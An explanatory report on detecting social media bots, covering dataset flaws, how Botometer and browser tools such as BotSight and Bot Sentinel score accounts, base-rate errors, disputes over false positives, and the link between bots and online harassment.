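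Other collections had similar flaws. In TwiBot-20, checking whether Twitter had verified an account was enough to tell bots from humans. The collection started from well-known users, and every verified account was automatically labelled human. In a 2011 collection built by using decoy accounts to trap spammers, an account's creation date was a strong clue to its label, because spam accounts don't last long and most of those trapped were new.

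Hays and colleagues then tested whether a classifier trained on some collections would work on another. They trained a random forest, a more powerful type of classifier, on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. The last column below gives its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans it classified correctly. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

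| Collection | Questions in a row | Accuracy of the simple rules | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | about 100% | 84% |
| Cresci-2015 | 3 | 98% | 99% | 83% |
| Decoy accounts, 2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| Gilani and colleagues | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| Retweeters, 2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

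The results in the last column are close to guessing for most collections. The two Cresci collections are exceptions because they share accounts, so when one is left out, some of its accounts are still in the other. The simple rules did worst on the 2019 collection of retweeters. The bots in that collection had been identified by the timing of their retweets, which Hays and colleagues didn't have, so a simple rule might have worked there too.

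Simple rules score well within the collection they were learned from but usually do little better than chance on others. This is what one would expect if the classifiers had learned how each team gathered its accounts. If the rules worked because bots really are simple, a rule learned from one collection should also work on the next.

Another test supports this reading. Hays and colleagues trained a decision tree on spam bots alone to identify which of seven collections each came from. It was right 97 per cent of the time. With each collection weighted equally, it scored 75 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which collection human accounts came from much better than chance. Since "human" should mean the same thing in every collection, the differences must come largely from where and how the researchers found the accounts.

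The random forests in the transfer test used at most four numbers, such as follower and tweet counts, because most collections had little else in common. A detector that uses the text of tweets might transfer better. The audit found similar results when it used all the features that each pair of collections shared, but this doesn't show how well methods that need text or network data would transfer. Feng and colleagues found that BotRGCN transferred better than other methods between communities within TwiBot-22. However, those communities were all labelled by the same process, so this is an easier test than transferring to another team's data.

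A newer result fits the audit's explanation. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, 2026) tested language models that judged accounts from instructions and a few examples, without being trained on a whole collection. On Cresci-2017, the models found only 46 per cent of the bots, and 58 per cent of the accounts they flagged were bots. Without training on the collection, a model has no way to learn that the word "earthquake" separates its bots from its human accounts. This is weak support, since the models were small or fairly old and may just have been bad at the task.

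The audit matters beyond computer science because social scientists often use bot detectors to clean their data. If a detector wrongly removes people who rarely like tweets, a study of public opinion loses those people without anyone noticing. Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that human labellers are more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagree with its opinions. Readers might misjudge hostile accounts in either direction. They may dismiss an insulting opponent as a bot or, like the participants in Appling and Briscoe's study, take anger as a sign of a real person.

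### Accounts run by language models

Most of these collections were made before anyone could cheaply run a Twitter account with a large language model. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which proposes a detector for such accounts, found only two suitable collections with enough accounts and kinds of data. One is Fox8-23, built around the fox8 botnet on Twitter. The other, BotSim-24, comes from a simulation in which language-model bots interact over several rounds.

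Fox8-23 and simulated data both have weaknesses that could be predicted from the audit. The bots in Fox8-23 are real, but its human accounts come from four older collections, including that of Gilani and colleagues. A classifier may therefore learn to distinguish 2023 tweets from 2016 tweets rather than bots from people. In a simulation, researchers know for certain which accounts are bots, but the bots do only what their designers thought of, and nobody is trying to hide them from a real platform.

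*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) introduces another simulated collection, GraphMind, whose bots imitate how people form social networks as well as how they write. The researchers trained detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on GraphMind and three other simulations. This is closer to what a platform faces when a new kind of bot appears. But a low score would be hard to interpret, because the detector might fail on anything that differs from Twitter in early 2022. One of the other simulations, OASIS, contained no people, so the researchers had to add 1,000 human accounts. Any difference between those accounts and the simulated ones could again reveal which accounts are bots.

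### No label for harassment

None of these collections is known to label harassment as well as automation. The bots in the collections that Hays and colleagues audited include spammers, fake followers, political promoters, accounts that pushed shares, and harmless bots that post art. TwiBot-22 records only whether an account is a bot. Its labelling rules included a check for whether an account's tweets were marked as sensitive, but the result served as evidence about automation and was not kept as a separate label.

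The closest thing to a collection of harassment accounts grew out of the 2017 attack on the Digital Forensic Research Lab. Beskow and Carley (2018), in *Its All in a Name*, studied that attack and another against journalists in Yemen, and noticed that many of the accounts had usernames of 15 random letters and digits. They wrote a program to recognise such names, ran it on 433 million tweets from December 2017 to June 2018, and found 1.7 million accounts. Of the 100 they looked at, 13 were already gone and the other 87 all seemed to be automated.

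These accounts typically had six followers and 54 tweets, compared with 277 followers and 8,216 tweets for the average Twitter account. Beskow and Carley point out that having few followers and tweets does not make an account less effective at intimidation. They also warn that decoy accounts mainly attract bots that follow people at random and may miss those that go after a chosen target. A detector trained on such data would be weakest at finding these targeted bots, which matter most to victims.

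But even this collection labels only automation, and Beskow and Carley thought many of the accounts were simply dormant. An operator can also avoid detection by choosing ordinary names.

A collection for studying abusive bots would need two labels for each account, one for who or what posts and one for whether it harasses a particular person. The second label requires the messages the account sent and some knowledge of the person who received them, since a reply that looks harmless alone may be one of 200 to the same person. Researchers could look for such accounts through targets' complaints, but Tuenti's experience suggests that this would take a lot of work. If about one reported account in twenty is fake, they would have to check some 2,000 reports to find 100 fake accounts, and people would be running some of those by hand.

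## Botometer: scoring how automated an account looks

Labelled collections like Cresci-2017 also served as training data for Botometer, the best-known public bot detector. Anyone could type in a Twitter username and get a score for how automated the account looked. Researchers at Indiana University and the University of Southern California launched it as BotOrNot in 2014, and it ran until Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023. Three of its developers, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), reported in *Botometer 101* that it received about a quarter of a million queries a day. Many came from social scientists trying to count the bots in political debates. Critics argue that many of the accounts counted as bots in the resulting studies were people.

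### From a username to a score

Version 4, which the developers introduced in 2020, starts by fetching the account's 200 most recent tweets, along with other users' tweets that mention it. It then turns this material into more than 1,000 features in six groups. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, listed 1,150 features for an earlier version, including these:

| Group | Examples |
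|---|---|
| Profile | Age of the account, digits in the username, default picture or not, tweets per hour |
| Friends | Ages, languages and follower counts of the accounts that it retweets or mentions, or that retweet or mention it |
| Network | How densely retweets and mentions connect the users around it |
| Timing | Time from one tweet, retweet or mention to the next |
| Content | Words per tweet, share of verbs, adjectives and pronouns |
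| Sentiment | How happy or agitated the words are, number of emoticons |

The list is long because Botometer summarises many of the measurements in eight ways. For the time between tweets, it records the shortest, longest, average and median gap, the standard deviation, and three numbers that describe the shape of the distribution. If a bot tweets exactly every ten minutes, the standard deviation of its gaps is zero, whereas someone who chats over lunch and then goes back to work has many short gaps and a few very long ones.

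The content features describe the form of the tweets, not their meaning. "I will thank you" and "I will hurt you" have the same number of words and the same parts of speech, so only the sentiment features can separate them. Botometer uses that difference as evidence of automation rather than abuse.

Earlier versions passed all these numbers to one random forest, a large set of decision trees that each use some of the features to classify the account as a bot or a human. If 70 of 100 trees classify it as a bot, the score is 0.7. A single forest detects bots less reliably when they have little in common. A fake follower may never tweet while a spammer may tweet all day, so a rule that catches one will miss the other.

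Version 4 therefore uses an ensemble of specialised classifiers, with one forest for each type of bot in the training data and another for humans, and combines their results into a single score. The developers' announcement, Indiana University's *Botometer V4*, says the specialised results can help explain a score, for example by showing that an account resembles a fake follower but not a spammer.

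Botometer gives each account two scores, one based on all the features and one that leaves out the content and sentiment features, which work only for English. The second score is better for accounts that tweet in other languages.

In the developers' tests, version 4 had an AUC of 0.99, meaning a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 99 per cent of the time. The test accounts were held back from training but came from the same collections as the training accounts, and Hays and colleagues showed how misleading such tests can be. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that Botometer may do worse on accounts unlike those it was trained on, and that it performs poorly on inactive ones.

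### Why a score is not a probability

A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that there is a 70 per cent chance that the account is a bot. It means only that the account looks more like the bots in the training data than an account with a score of 0.3 does. The chance that it is a bot also depends on how common bots are among the accounts someone is checking. If that share is p, Bayes' rule gives

P(bot | score) = p × B / (p × B + (1 − p) × H),

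where B is how often bots get this score and H is how often humans do. Suppose a certain score is four times as common among bots as among humans. If half of the accounts are bots, an account with that score has an 80 per cent chance of being one. If 15 per cent are bots, the chance is 41 per cent, and if 5 per cent are, it is only 17 per cent.

Users often read the scores as probabilities anyway, so the developers changed the scale on the website from 0–1 to 0–5. They also added a "complete automation probability", which combines the score with an assumed share of bots. That share was 15 per cent, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022). The figure came from Varol and colleagues, who had used an earlier version of Botometer to estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of active English-language accounts were bots. The probability is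 therefore reliable only for groups of accounts with about that share of bots, and someone checking the replies to a journalist has no way of knowing whether about 15 per cent of the accounts replying are bots.

*Botometer 101* gives the example of an account with a score of 0.96 and a complete automation probability of 90 per cent, meaning that 90 per cent of accounts scoring at least 0.96 are bots and 10 per cent are human. The guide calls this a false positive rate of 10 per cent, but it is the share of flagged accounts that are human, which can be very different from the share of humans who are flagged.

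### How the share of bots changes the result

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 accounts, finds 90 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the humans.

| Share of bots | Bots | Correctly flagged | Humans | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 95,000 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

If 5 per cent of the accounts are bots, slightly more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people, even though the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of humans. If 20 per cent are bots, that share falls to about one in five.

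These errors also distort estimates of how many bots there are. In the first case the detector flags 9,250 accounts, so a researcher who simply counted them would report almost twice as many bots as there really are. With no bots at all, it would still flag 5,000 people. A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

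Here the correction gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5 per cent, which is right. But when bots are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. A researcher who thought the rate was 9 per cent would conclude that only 0.3 per cent of the accounts were bots. The error rates have to be right for the accounts in the study, and someone has to check a sample by hand to find them.

### Pew's two-thirds

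The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used Botometer for one of the best-known estimates of bot activity. *Bots in the Twittersphere* (Wojcik, Messing and colleagues, 2018) examined about 1.2 million tweets from the summer of 2017 that linked to 2,315 popular websites. "Suspected bots" had posted 66 per cent of all the links, 90 per cent of those to adult sites, and 57 per cent of those to news sites with political content.

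These are shares of links, not of accounts, so a few busy accounts can change them a lot. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 per cent of all links to news sites, while the 500 most active humans posted 6 per cent.

Wojcik and colleagues counted an account as a suspected bot if it scored 0.43 or more. On 100 accounts they had labelled by hand, the best cut-off was 0.37, which gave a precision of 82 per cent and a recall of 86 per cent. On 206 accounts other researchers had labelled, the best cut-off was 0.42, with an accuracy of 78 per cent. They also found that Twitter had suspended suspected bots 4.6 times as often as other accounts. This is some support for the scores, although their figures imply that Twitter had suspended only about 9 per cent of the suspected bots.

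The estimate is more reliable than the base-rate example might suggest, because suspected bots were common in this sample. Judging by the suspension figures, they made up about 43 per cent of the 140,545 accounts. With a precision of 82 per cent and a recall of 86 per cent, the people Botometer wrongly flagged would nearly cancel out the bots it missed. But these rates come from the same 100 accounts that the team used to compare cut-offs. They also may not hold for links, because mistaking one very active person for a bot means counting all of that person's links as bot links.

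The team also didn't try to separate good bots from bad ones. The suspected bots included 1,980 verified accounts, such as those of established media organisations, but leaving these out didn't change the 66 per cent figure.

### The false-positive dispute

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. They used 1,018 German and American politicians, 955 bots, most of which identified themselves as bots, and a set of accounts that the tool's developers had labelled for training. They checked every account's score in Botometer version 3 daily for three months in 2019.

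They then adjusted the mix so that 15 per cent of the accounts were bots. At a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used, Botometer missed 80 per cent of the bots, and only 59 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots, even though it can be calculated that it flagged only about 2.5 per cent of the humans. When German politicians were the only humans in the mix, it missed 90 per cent of the bots, and only 24 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots.

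The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 per cent of the newly collected bots scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, as did 7 per cent of the German politicians. Two researchers who ran the same study in different weeks could therefore count different accounts as bots.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged and found only one automated account, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The developers later added the accounts from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study to the training data for version 4. This was sensible, but those accounts can no longer serve as an independent test.

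Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still considered Botometer useful if researchers checked its results by hand, but Gallwitz and Kreil called the whole field of social bot research "fundamentally flawed". They argued that Botometer studies are circular because choosing the best cut-off requires knowing how common bots are, which is what the researchers are trying to find out.

This is a fair criticism of studies that just count the accounts above a cut-off. In *Botometer 101*, for example, the developers compared tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple's shares. At a cut-off of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets, but at 0.7 they posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. The criticism doesn't apply to an estimate that corrects for known error rates, because the correction doesn't require knowing the share of bots beforehand.

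Gallwitz and Kreil's manual checks are harder to rebut. They repeated the German study, which had estimated in 2017 that 9.9 per cent of the followers of seven political parties were bots. With the same cut-off in 2019, they got 51.8 per cent. They then inspected a sample of the flagged accounts by hand, as well as a sample from a study of tweets about vaccines whose lead author had shared the data.

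| Accounts | Flagged by Botometer | Inspected | Bots, in Gallwitz and Kreil's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 270,572 | 109 | 0 |
| Users who tweeted about vaccines | 197,971 | 121 | 5, none malicious |

More than a fifth of the flagged party followers had tweeted only once. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet nearly the highest possible score. One of these users had written to Microsoft for help with her account and never got an answer. The supposed vaccine bots included paediatricians, researchers and a former director at the World Health Organization. The five real bots posted things like job openings or links about pit bulls.

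### The developers' reply

*Botometer 101* had already accused some critics of picking accounts that Botometer was bound to misclassify. Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who included two of Botometer's developers, replied more fully in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They define a bot as any account that is wholly or partly automated, and object that Gallwitz and Kreil counted as human both automatic news feeds and accounts that cross-posted through apps. They also object to tests on politicians, because a politician's staff often run the account with special software. Gallwitz and Kreil had emphasised that in April 2018 Botometer flagged 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter.

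Cresci and colleagues also say that Gallwitz and Kreil didn't really repeat the German study, because they looked at different followers, used a different version of Botometer, inspected only 0.04 per cent of the accounts and ignored suspended ones.

The 0.04 per cent hardly matters, because a sample's reliability depends on its size, not on the share of the population it covers. If 3 per cent of the flagged party followers had been bots, a sample of 109 would have contained at least one about 96 per cent of the time. Including the missing accounts wouldn't improve Botometer's accuracy much either. Eleven accounts in the vaccine sample had disappeared before Gallwitz and Kreil could inspect them. Even if all eleven were bots, only 16 of the 132 accounts in the full sample (12 per cent) would have been automated.

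The objection about definitions is stronger, but it covers only some of the accounts. It could apply to a politician's office, which may well use scheduling software, but no definition of automation covers a woman who tweets once to ask for technical help.

Gallwitz and Kreil overreach when they conclude that the best estimate of bots among the party followers is zero. A sample of 109 can't rule out that just under three per cent of the flagged accounts were bots, which would be roughly 8,000 accounts. They didn't inspect any of the accounts that Botometer had scored as human. They also judged accounts one at a time, which is how people missed the bots in the Rome election. They tested only one detector, so their results are weak evidence about methods that compare accounts with one another.

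The two sides give similar practical advice. Cresci and colleagues tell researchers to check a sample by hand, try several cut-offs and share their data. These steps would have exposed most of the errors Gallwitz and Kreil found.

The choice of cut-off became a public issue in 2022, when Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying Twitter. Twitter said that fewer than 5 per cent of its accounts were fakes or spammers. Botometer's creators wrote in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that bots were hard to count because many accounts mix automated and human behaviour. Musk's team then used Botometer to claim that 33 per cent of "visible accounts" were false or spam. According to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*, Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, said the figure "doesn't mean anything" because the team hadn't said what cut-off it used.

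### Which accounts people checked

Unlike researchers, members of the public used Botometer to look up single accounts that had made them suspicious. Elmas (2026) studied these checks in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, using Botometer's logs from September 2020 to June 2023.

Most of the 251 million queries in the logs came from programs working through long lists. To separate out the people, Elmas first removed every user who had ever sent more than 500 queries in a day. These made up 2 per cent of users but had sent 97.5 per cent of the queries. Elmas then removed anyone who had sent more than ten queries with a median gap of less than ten seconds, which is too fast to read the results. Elmas counted a user's repeated lookups of the same account in a day as one check. That left 1,182,588 checks of 834,749 accounts. Some slow scripts may have remained, but stricter limits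 hardly changed the main results.

Elmas compared the checked accounts with a large sample of accounts that were tweeting in the same period:

| | Checked accounts | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| No more than 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median number of tweets | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| Default handle | 9.6% | 8.8% |

The typical target was thus an established account with a moderate following, not a new one with no friends. People see such accounts more often and have more chances to become suspicious of them, so they may not find them inherently more suspicious.

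Default handles, the usernames Twitter generates from a name and a long string of digits, were barely more common among the checked accounts, although many people consider them a typical sign of a bot. Elmas concludes that people react to what an account does rather than to its name. However, the logs cover only accounts that users were unsure about, and someone who is certain that a string of digits means a bot has no reason to check. January 2023 was an exception, when groups of 5 to 15 users checked 212 accounts within four days, most of them with default handles.

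People were much more likely to check accounts that posted about politics or cryptocurrency, or that advertised something. They rarely checked fans of Korean pop groups, although these fans often post large amounts of repetitive material under pseudonyms. This suggests that suspicion depends more on what an account promotes than on how automated it looks. Another possible reason, according to Elmas, is that Botometer's mostly English-speaking users don't come across many K-pop fans.

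Botometer scores seldom strongly supported these suspicions. The median score was 0.35, and only 16.5 per cent of the accounts scored 0.8 or more. Accounts that were checked more often tended to score higher, with a median of 0.34 for those checked once and 0.62 for the 530 accounts checked at least 50 times.

Elmas also identified 801 accounts that at least five users had checked on the same day. Their median score was 0.63. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3 per cent of them, compared with an estimated 12.9 per cent of checked accounts in general. The gap remained after Elmas allowed for differences in score, followers, number of tweets and political content. Suspicion from several people therefore seems to be better evidence than one person's hunch. It is still not very good evidence of automation, because X also suspends accounts run by people, and users who suspect an account may report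 it, which could help get it suspended.

Botometer let visitors label an account and explain why. Only 2.5 per cent of the explanations for the label "bot" mentioned harassment or publishing private details. The scores may be a poor guide to accounts that harass people in replies, because replies made up about 41 per cent of posts by the lowest-scoring group of checked accounts and 2 per cent of posts by the highest-scoring group.

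Among accounts that many users checked, those that mostly replied to people had a median score of 0.48, lower than for any other kind of behaviour. Elmas suggests that when people check a combative opponent, the opponent is usually human. Another possible explanation is that Botometer scores argumentative bots too low, because it was trained mainly on spammers, fake followers and promoters.

### "You're a bot" as an insult

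Accusing someone of being a bot can be a form of abuse. Elmas cites a 2024 study by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner of public replies that call another Twitter user a bot, which found that people increasingly used the accusation to discredit and dehumanise others in political discussions. The accuser avoids having to answer an argument, and the accused can't easily disprove the claim. In 88 per cent of their explanations for labelling an account "human", Botometer's visitors relied on identity, for instance by saying that the account was theirs or a friend's, which a bot's operator could also say.

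Yang and colleagues noticed users calling people they disagreed with "bots" and citing Botometer as proof, and described this as misuse. A Botometer score can make the accusation look scientific, but if 5 per cent of accounts are bots, even the fairly good detector in the example above would be wrong about half of the accounts it flagged. The accusation can become harassment if a crowd repeats it to the same person.

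### After Twitter restricted its data

Botometer had to fetch new tweets for every check, so it depended on Twitter's API. Public use peaked at 79,621 checks in January 2023 and then declined as Twitter tightened access. In June people were still making about 520 checks a day, but by early July there were none.

Its successor, Botometer X, can only look up old scores. All of them are based on data from before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Each score is dated. In the documentation's example, Botometer's own Twitter account has a score of 0.09 for 27 May 2023. Researchers can look up many accounts at once and don't need a developer account with X.

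The archived scores come from BotometerLite, a faster and simpler model that uses only profile information, such as the number of followers, and not what an account posts or whom it replies to. According to the catalogue entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, users can also calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves.

The archive is helpful for studying old tweets because it preserves how an account looked at the time, but it is much less helpful to someone receiving abuse now. An account opened after May 2023 has no archived score, and an older one may have changed owner or purpose since then. To get a current score, the target would first have to get the abusive account's data from X, which now charges for access.

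## Browser tools that mark accounts for readers: the 2016 plug-in, BotSight and Bot Sentinel

To check an account with Botometer, people had to suspect it and then leave Twitter to type in its name. Elmas found that 83 per cent of the visitors who checked accounts did so on only one day. A browser extension, a small program that adds functions to a web browser, can instead label accounts on the page while someone reads. Most of these tools estimate whether an account is automated. Bot Sentinel, which started in 2018, estimates whether an account behaves like those that break Twitter's rules, which is usually more useful to someone receiving abuse.

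### How a label gets onto the page

A browser extension can read and change the web pages its user opens. On Twitter, it typically searches the page for usernames or tweets and sends them to a server. The server collects information about each account and runs a classifier, or looks the account up in a stored list. The extension then inserts a coloured mark or a number beside the name. The label appears only in that user's browser and does not affect the account.

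*PhishAri* (2013) describes an early extension of this kind, which looked for links to phishing pages (imitations of real websites that steal passwords). It sent each tweet's ID number to a separate server and showed a green or red indicator. Users had to wait while the server queried Twitter and calculated its features. The design also reduces privacy, because whoever runs the server can see which tweets a person is reading.

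A stored list is faster because the server has already classified the accounts, but it omits accounts that nobody has checked. Bot Sentinel adds the accounts it classifies to a public database. According to Firefox-Stats, a site that collects information about extensions, one user complained that the extension showed "unknown" for the vast majority of accounts and that a new report took over a minute or never came. Such gaps matter for harassment because an attacker can keep opening new accounts, as someone apparently did to send Julia Angwin two insults every morning.

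### The plug-in of 2016

Alarifi and colleagues built a plug-in around their classifier. It warned users when they clicked on an account, before they opened or followed it. The group had called an earlier version the Twitter Sybils Detector.

This timing is useful against scams and fake popularity, where the harm begins when someone follows an account or visits its page. It is less useful against harassment, because an insult usually arrives as a reply and the target reads it before having any reason to click on the sender's account.

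The study's abstract gives no accuracy for the plug-in. According to *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is* (Kats and Sharif, 2022), nine participants in the same study labelled the accounts, and their majority vote was right 96 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on those labels could have been much less accurate.

### BotSight

The security company NortonLifeLock released BotSight in 2020 as a browser extension and an iPhone app. It put a percentage beside each username, and a green or red flag showed whether the account was likely to be human. According to the company's description, reproduced in Firefox-Stats' *BotSight*, the extension also marked usernames in replies and usernames mentioned in tweets. That would cover much of the abuse people receive in public.

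The classifier used more than 20 features, including how random the username looked, whether Twitter had verified the account and how fast it was gaining followers. It mostly ignored the content of tweets, so an account that sent threats could get the same score as one that sent compliments. Daniel Kats, the principal researcher, said in CyberWire's *Detecting Twitter bots in real time* (2020) that the team counted hashtags and mentions but tried not to look at the content, partly to keep its own biases out.

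Kats said that the percentages were "calibrated", which means that about 80 per cent of the accounts marked 80 per cent should be bots. Botometer's raw scores aren't calibrated this way. But calibrated percentages, like Botometer's "complete automation probability", are right only for a particular share of bots. NortonLifeLock's *Introducing BotSight* estimates that bots posted about 5 per cent of all tweets, but up to 20 per cent on trending topics. If the company calibrated the percentages for a group in which 5 per cent of accounts were bots, an account marked 50 per cent in a group with 20 per cent bots would have about an 83 per cent chance of being a bot, provided that bots and people look the same in both groups. The percentages shown for the accounts attacking one person could therefore be too high or too low.

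The published accuracy is an AUC of 0.967 "on popular research datasets". Hays and colleagues later showed that such results are a poor guide to accuracy on accounts outside those datasets. Kats had already told CyberWire that the standard datasets did not represent how people currently used Twitter, and that the real world was much messier.

The team tried to correct for this. Employees used BotSight for about five months before its release and reported odd results. They found that celebrities often looked like bots because they used software to publish the same post on several sites at once. The team also trained the classifier on some types of bot and tested it on a type it had not seen, a harder test than the usual one. But NortonLifeLock gave no accuracy figure for the accounts that users came across, and called BotSight a research prototype. Its first users had analysed over 100,000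 accounts, so an error rate of 1 per cent would have meant about 1,000 wrong labels.

One of the people it got wrong was Bill Bennett, a journalist in New Zealand. BotSight gave him a score of 80 per cent and described his account as "almost certainly a bot", as he recounts in *Turns out I’m almost certainly a bot*. Bennett asked the company why, and Kats gave three reasons:

| What BotSight noticed | Bennett's explanation |
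|---|---|
| @billbennettnz is long and contains unusual letter pairs, such as "lb" and "tn" | Other Bill Bennetts had taken the obvious usernames |
| He followed 2,888 accounts, a lot for his number of followers | He followed people who might be news sources |
| He rarely liked tweets | He had no particular explanation, but said he often joined discussions, which most bots couldn't do |

The percentages could have been accurate despite Bennett's case, because one in five accounts with a score of 80 per cent would then belong to a person, as his did. The wording is more at fault, because "almost certainly" overstates an 80 per cent chance. Bennett was not very worried, but he got work through Twitter and considered unfollowing people to look more human.

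BotSight may also have been weak at finding bots that abuse people. Kats described bots as accounts that mostly retweet or post generic tweets and rarely reply. If the classifier learned that pattern, it would have given a low score to a bot that mostly replied to people with insults.

### Bot Sentinel

Christopher Bouzy, an American technology entrepreneur, founded Bot Sentinel after the Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Its classifier was trained on tweets from accounts that Twitter had suspended. It gives each account a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how closely it resembles accounts that break Twitter's rules, so a high score doesn't mean that a program runs the account. A person who constantly insults strangers should score higher than a bot that posts weather forecasts.

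Bot Sentinel's name makes its scores easy to misunderstand, and researchers have used them to find bots. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) describes a collection of accounts from the 2020 US election that began with Bot Sentinel's ratings. Bot Sentinel supplied 10,324 supposed bots, but only 2,180 remained after a check with Botometer. The check also removed most of the accounts rated normal, so a removal did not always mean that the tools disagreed.

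The researchers then added 2,389 accounts that Twitter had suspended, which brought the number of "bots" to 4,569. Six months later, they found that Twitter had suspended 51 per cent of these bots. This is weak support for the labels, since more than half of the bots were included because Twitter had suspended them. Another 34 per cent had been removed, compared with 6.3 per cent of the normal accounts. This is better evidence, but it applies to the combined method and not to Bot Sentinel alone.

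Bot Sentinel's pages in the Chrome and Firefox extension stores list no accuracy figure. Some reviewers on the Chrome page complain of wrong scores. One reported a rating of 41 per cent despite rarely swearing or criticising individuals, and suspected that other people's reports had raised it. Another wrote that the tool labelled accounts "disruptive" for swearing a lot but labelled malicious bots "normal". If swearing does raise the score, a harassment target who swears back at attackers could also get a bad rating.

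The extension averaged 3.6 out of 5 on Chrome and 4 out of 5 on Firefox, so many users evidently liked it. Reviews are a poor measure of accuracy, though, because people with a grievance are more likely to write one.

### The abuse of Meghan Markle

Meghan Markle, the Duchess of Sussex, has called herself the world's "most trolled person" of 2019 (Cheng, 2021, *Duchess Meghan was target of organised hate campaign on Twitter, report says*). In October 2021 Bot Sentinel investigated the abuse of her and her husband, Prince Harry. It used hashtags and keywords to collect 114,000 tweets about the couple, sorted them by sentiment and repetitiveness, and had people examine things like altered photographs.

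Bot Sentinel's *Twitter Hate Accounts Targeting Harry and Meghan, Duke and Duchess of Sussex* (2021) identifies 55 accounts that existed mainly to attack the couple and 28 more that mainly amplified those accounts. Combined with "the help of their 187,631 followers", these 83 accounts were responsible for about 70 per cent of the hateful content. The 83 accounts may well have started much of the abuse, but Bot Sentinel gives no separate figure for them, so it is unclear how much they wrote themselves.

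Bot Sentinel had set out to learn whether automated accounts, impostors or trolls were behind the hatred. It concluded that most of the activity wasn't "organic", but gave no count of bots. The behaviour it described sounds human. Some accounts claimed to be parodies or used coded racist language to avoid suspension, some locked their profiles when threatened, and at least one openly recruited others. According to Her.ie, Bouzy said the campaign "comes from people who know how to manipulate the algorithms" and that they were paid. So people probably ran most of the main accounts, and a tool that looked only for automation would not have flagged them.

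Twitter investigated and found no evidence of "widespread coordination", although it acted against users who had broken its rules. This is hard to reconcile with Bot Sentinel's finding that the accounts were "brazenly coordinating". The two may disagree partly about what counts as coordination. Bot Sentinel identified the network from follows, retweets and mentions, which also connect people who only share an obsession. Open recruitment is stronger evidence of coordination, but that evidence concerned one account.

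In January 2022, Bot Sentinel reported that attacks on the couple had become a "cottage industry" for a few influencers, who made money from YouTube advertisements. That income gives people a reason to produce abuse themselves. Bouzy also researched attacks on the actor Amber Heard, partly as paid work for her lawyers. The payment is a reason to want an independent check of the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because it relies on Bot Sentinel's internal tools.

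### What share of abuse comes from bots

Good figures for the share of abuse that comes from bots are hard to find. Research on abuse often records what a message said but not what kind of account sent it. For example, *Shooting the Messenger?* (2025) examined 60,684 replies to 200 popular accounts of Spanish journalists and media outlets around the general election of July 2023. A language model flagged possible abuse and a researcher checked it, which left 1,478 replies (2.4 per cent) containing harassment or hate. About a third of these attacked people other than the journalists or outlets. The study's seven categories, which include insults, political hate and sexism, describe the content of the abuse, not whether a program posted it.

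Estimates of bots in general don't measure what share of abusive tweets come from bots. NortonLifeLock's figure of 5 per cent covers tweets of every kind, and that share could be much higher or lower among abusive ones.

If researchers ran a bot detector on every account that sent abuse, and few of those accounts were bots, many of the accounts it flagged would belong to people. The detector might also miss bots that mostly reply. Public accusations are no better as evidence. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) warned against using them to train or test detectors because people so often use "bot" as an insult.

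The answer also depends on whether one counts accounts or messages. If ten bots each send a journalist 100 insults and 500 people each send one, bots are only 2 per cent of the abusive accounts but send two-thirds of the abusive messages. Someone deciding whom to block might care about the share of accounts, while someone trying to clear an inbox might care about the share of messages.

### Whether labels improve people's judgement

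Kats and Sharif tested how well people identify bots without a tool by showing 297 participants screenshots of 20 Twitter accounts, half of which were bots. Participants were right 68 per cent of the time. They mistook 40 per cent of the bots for genuine accounts and 23 per cent of the genuine accounts for bots. Halfway through, the researchers showed them a short definition of a bot and its goals, but this didn't improve their overall performance.

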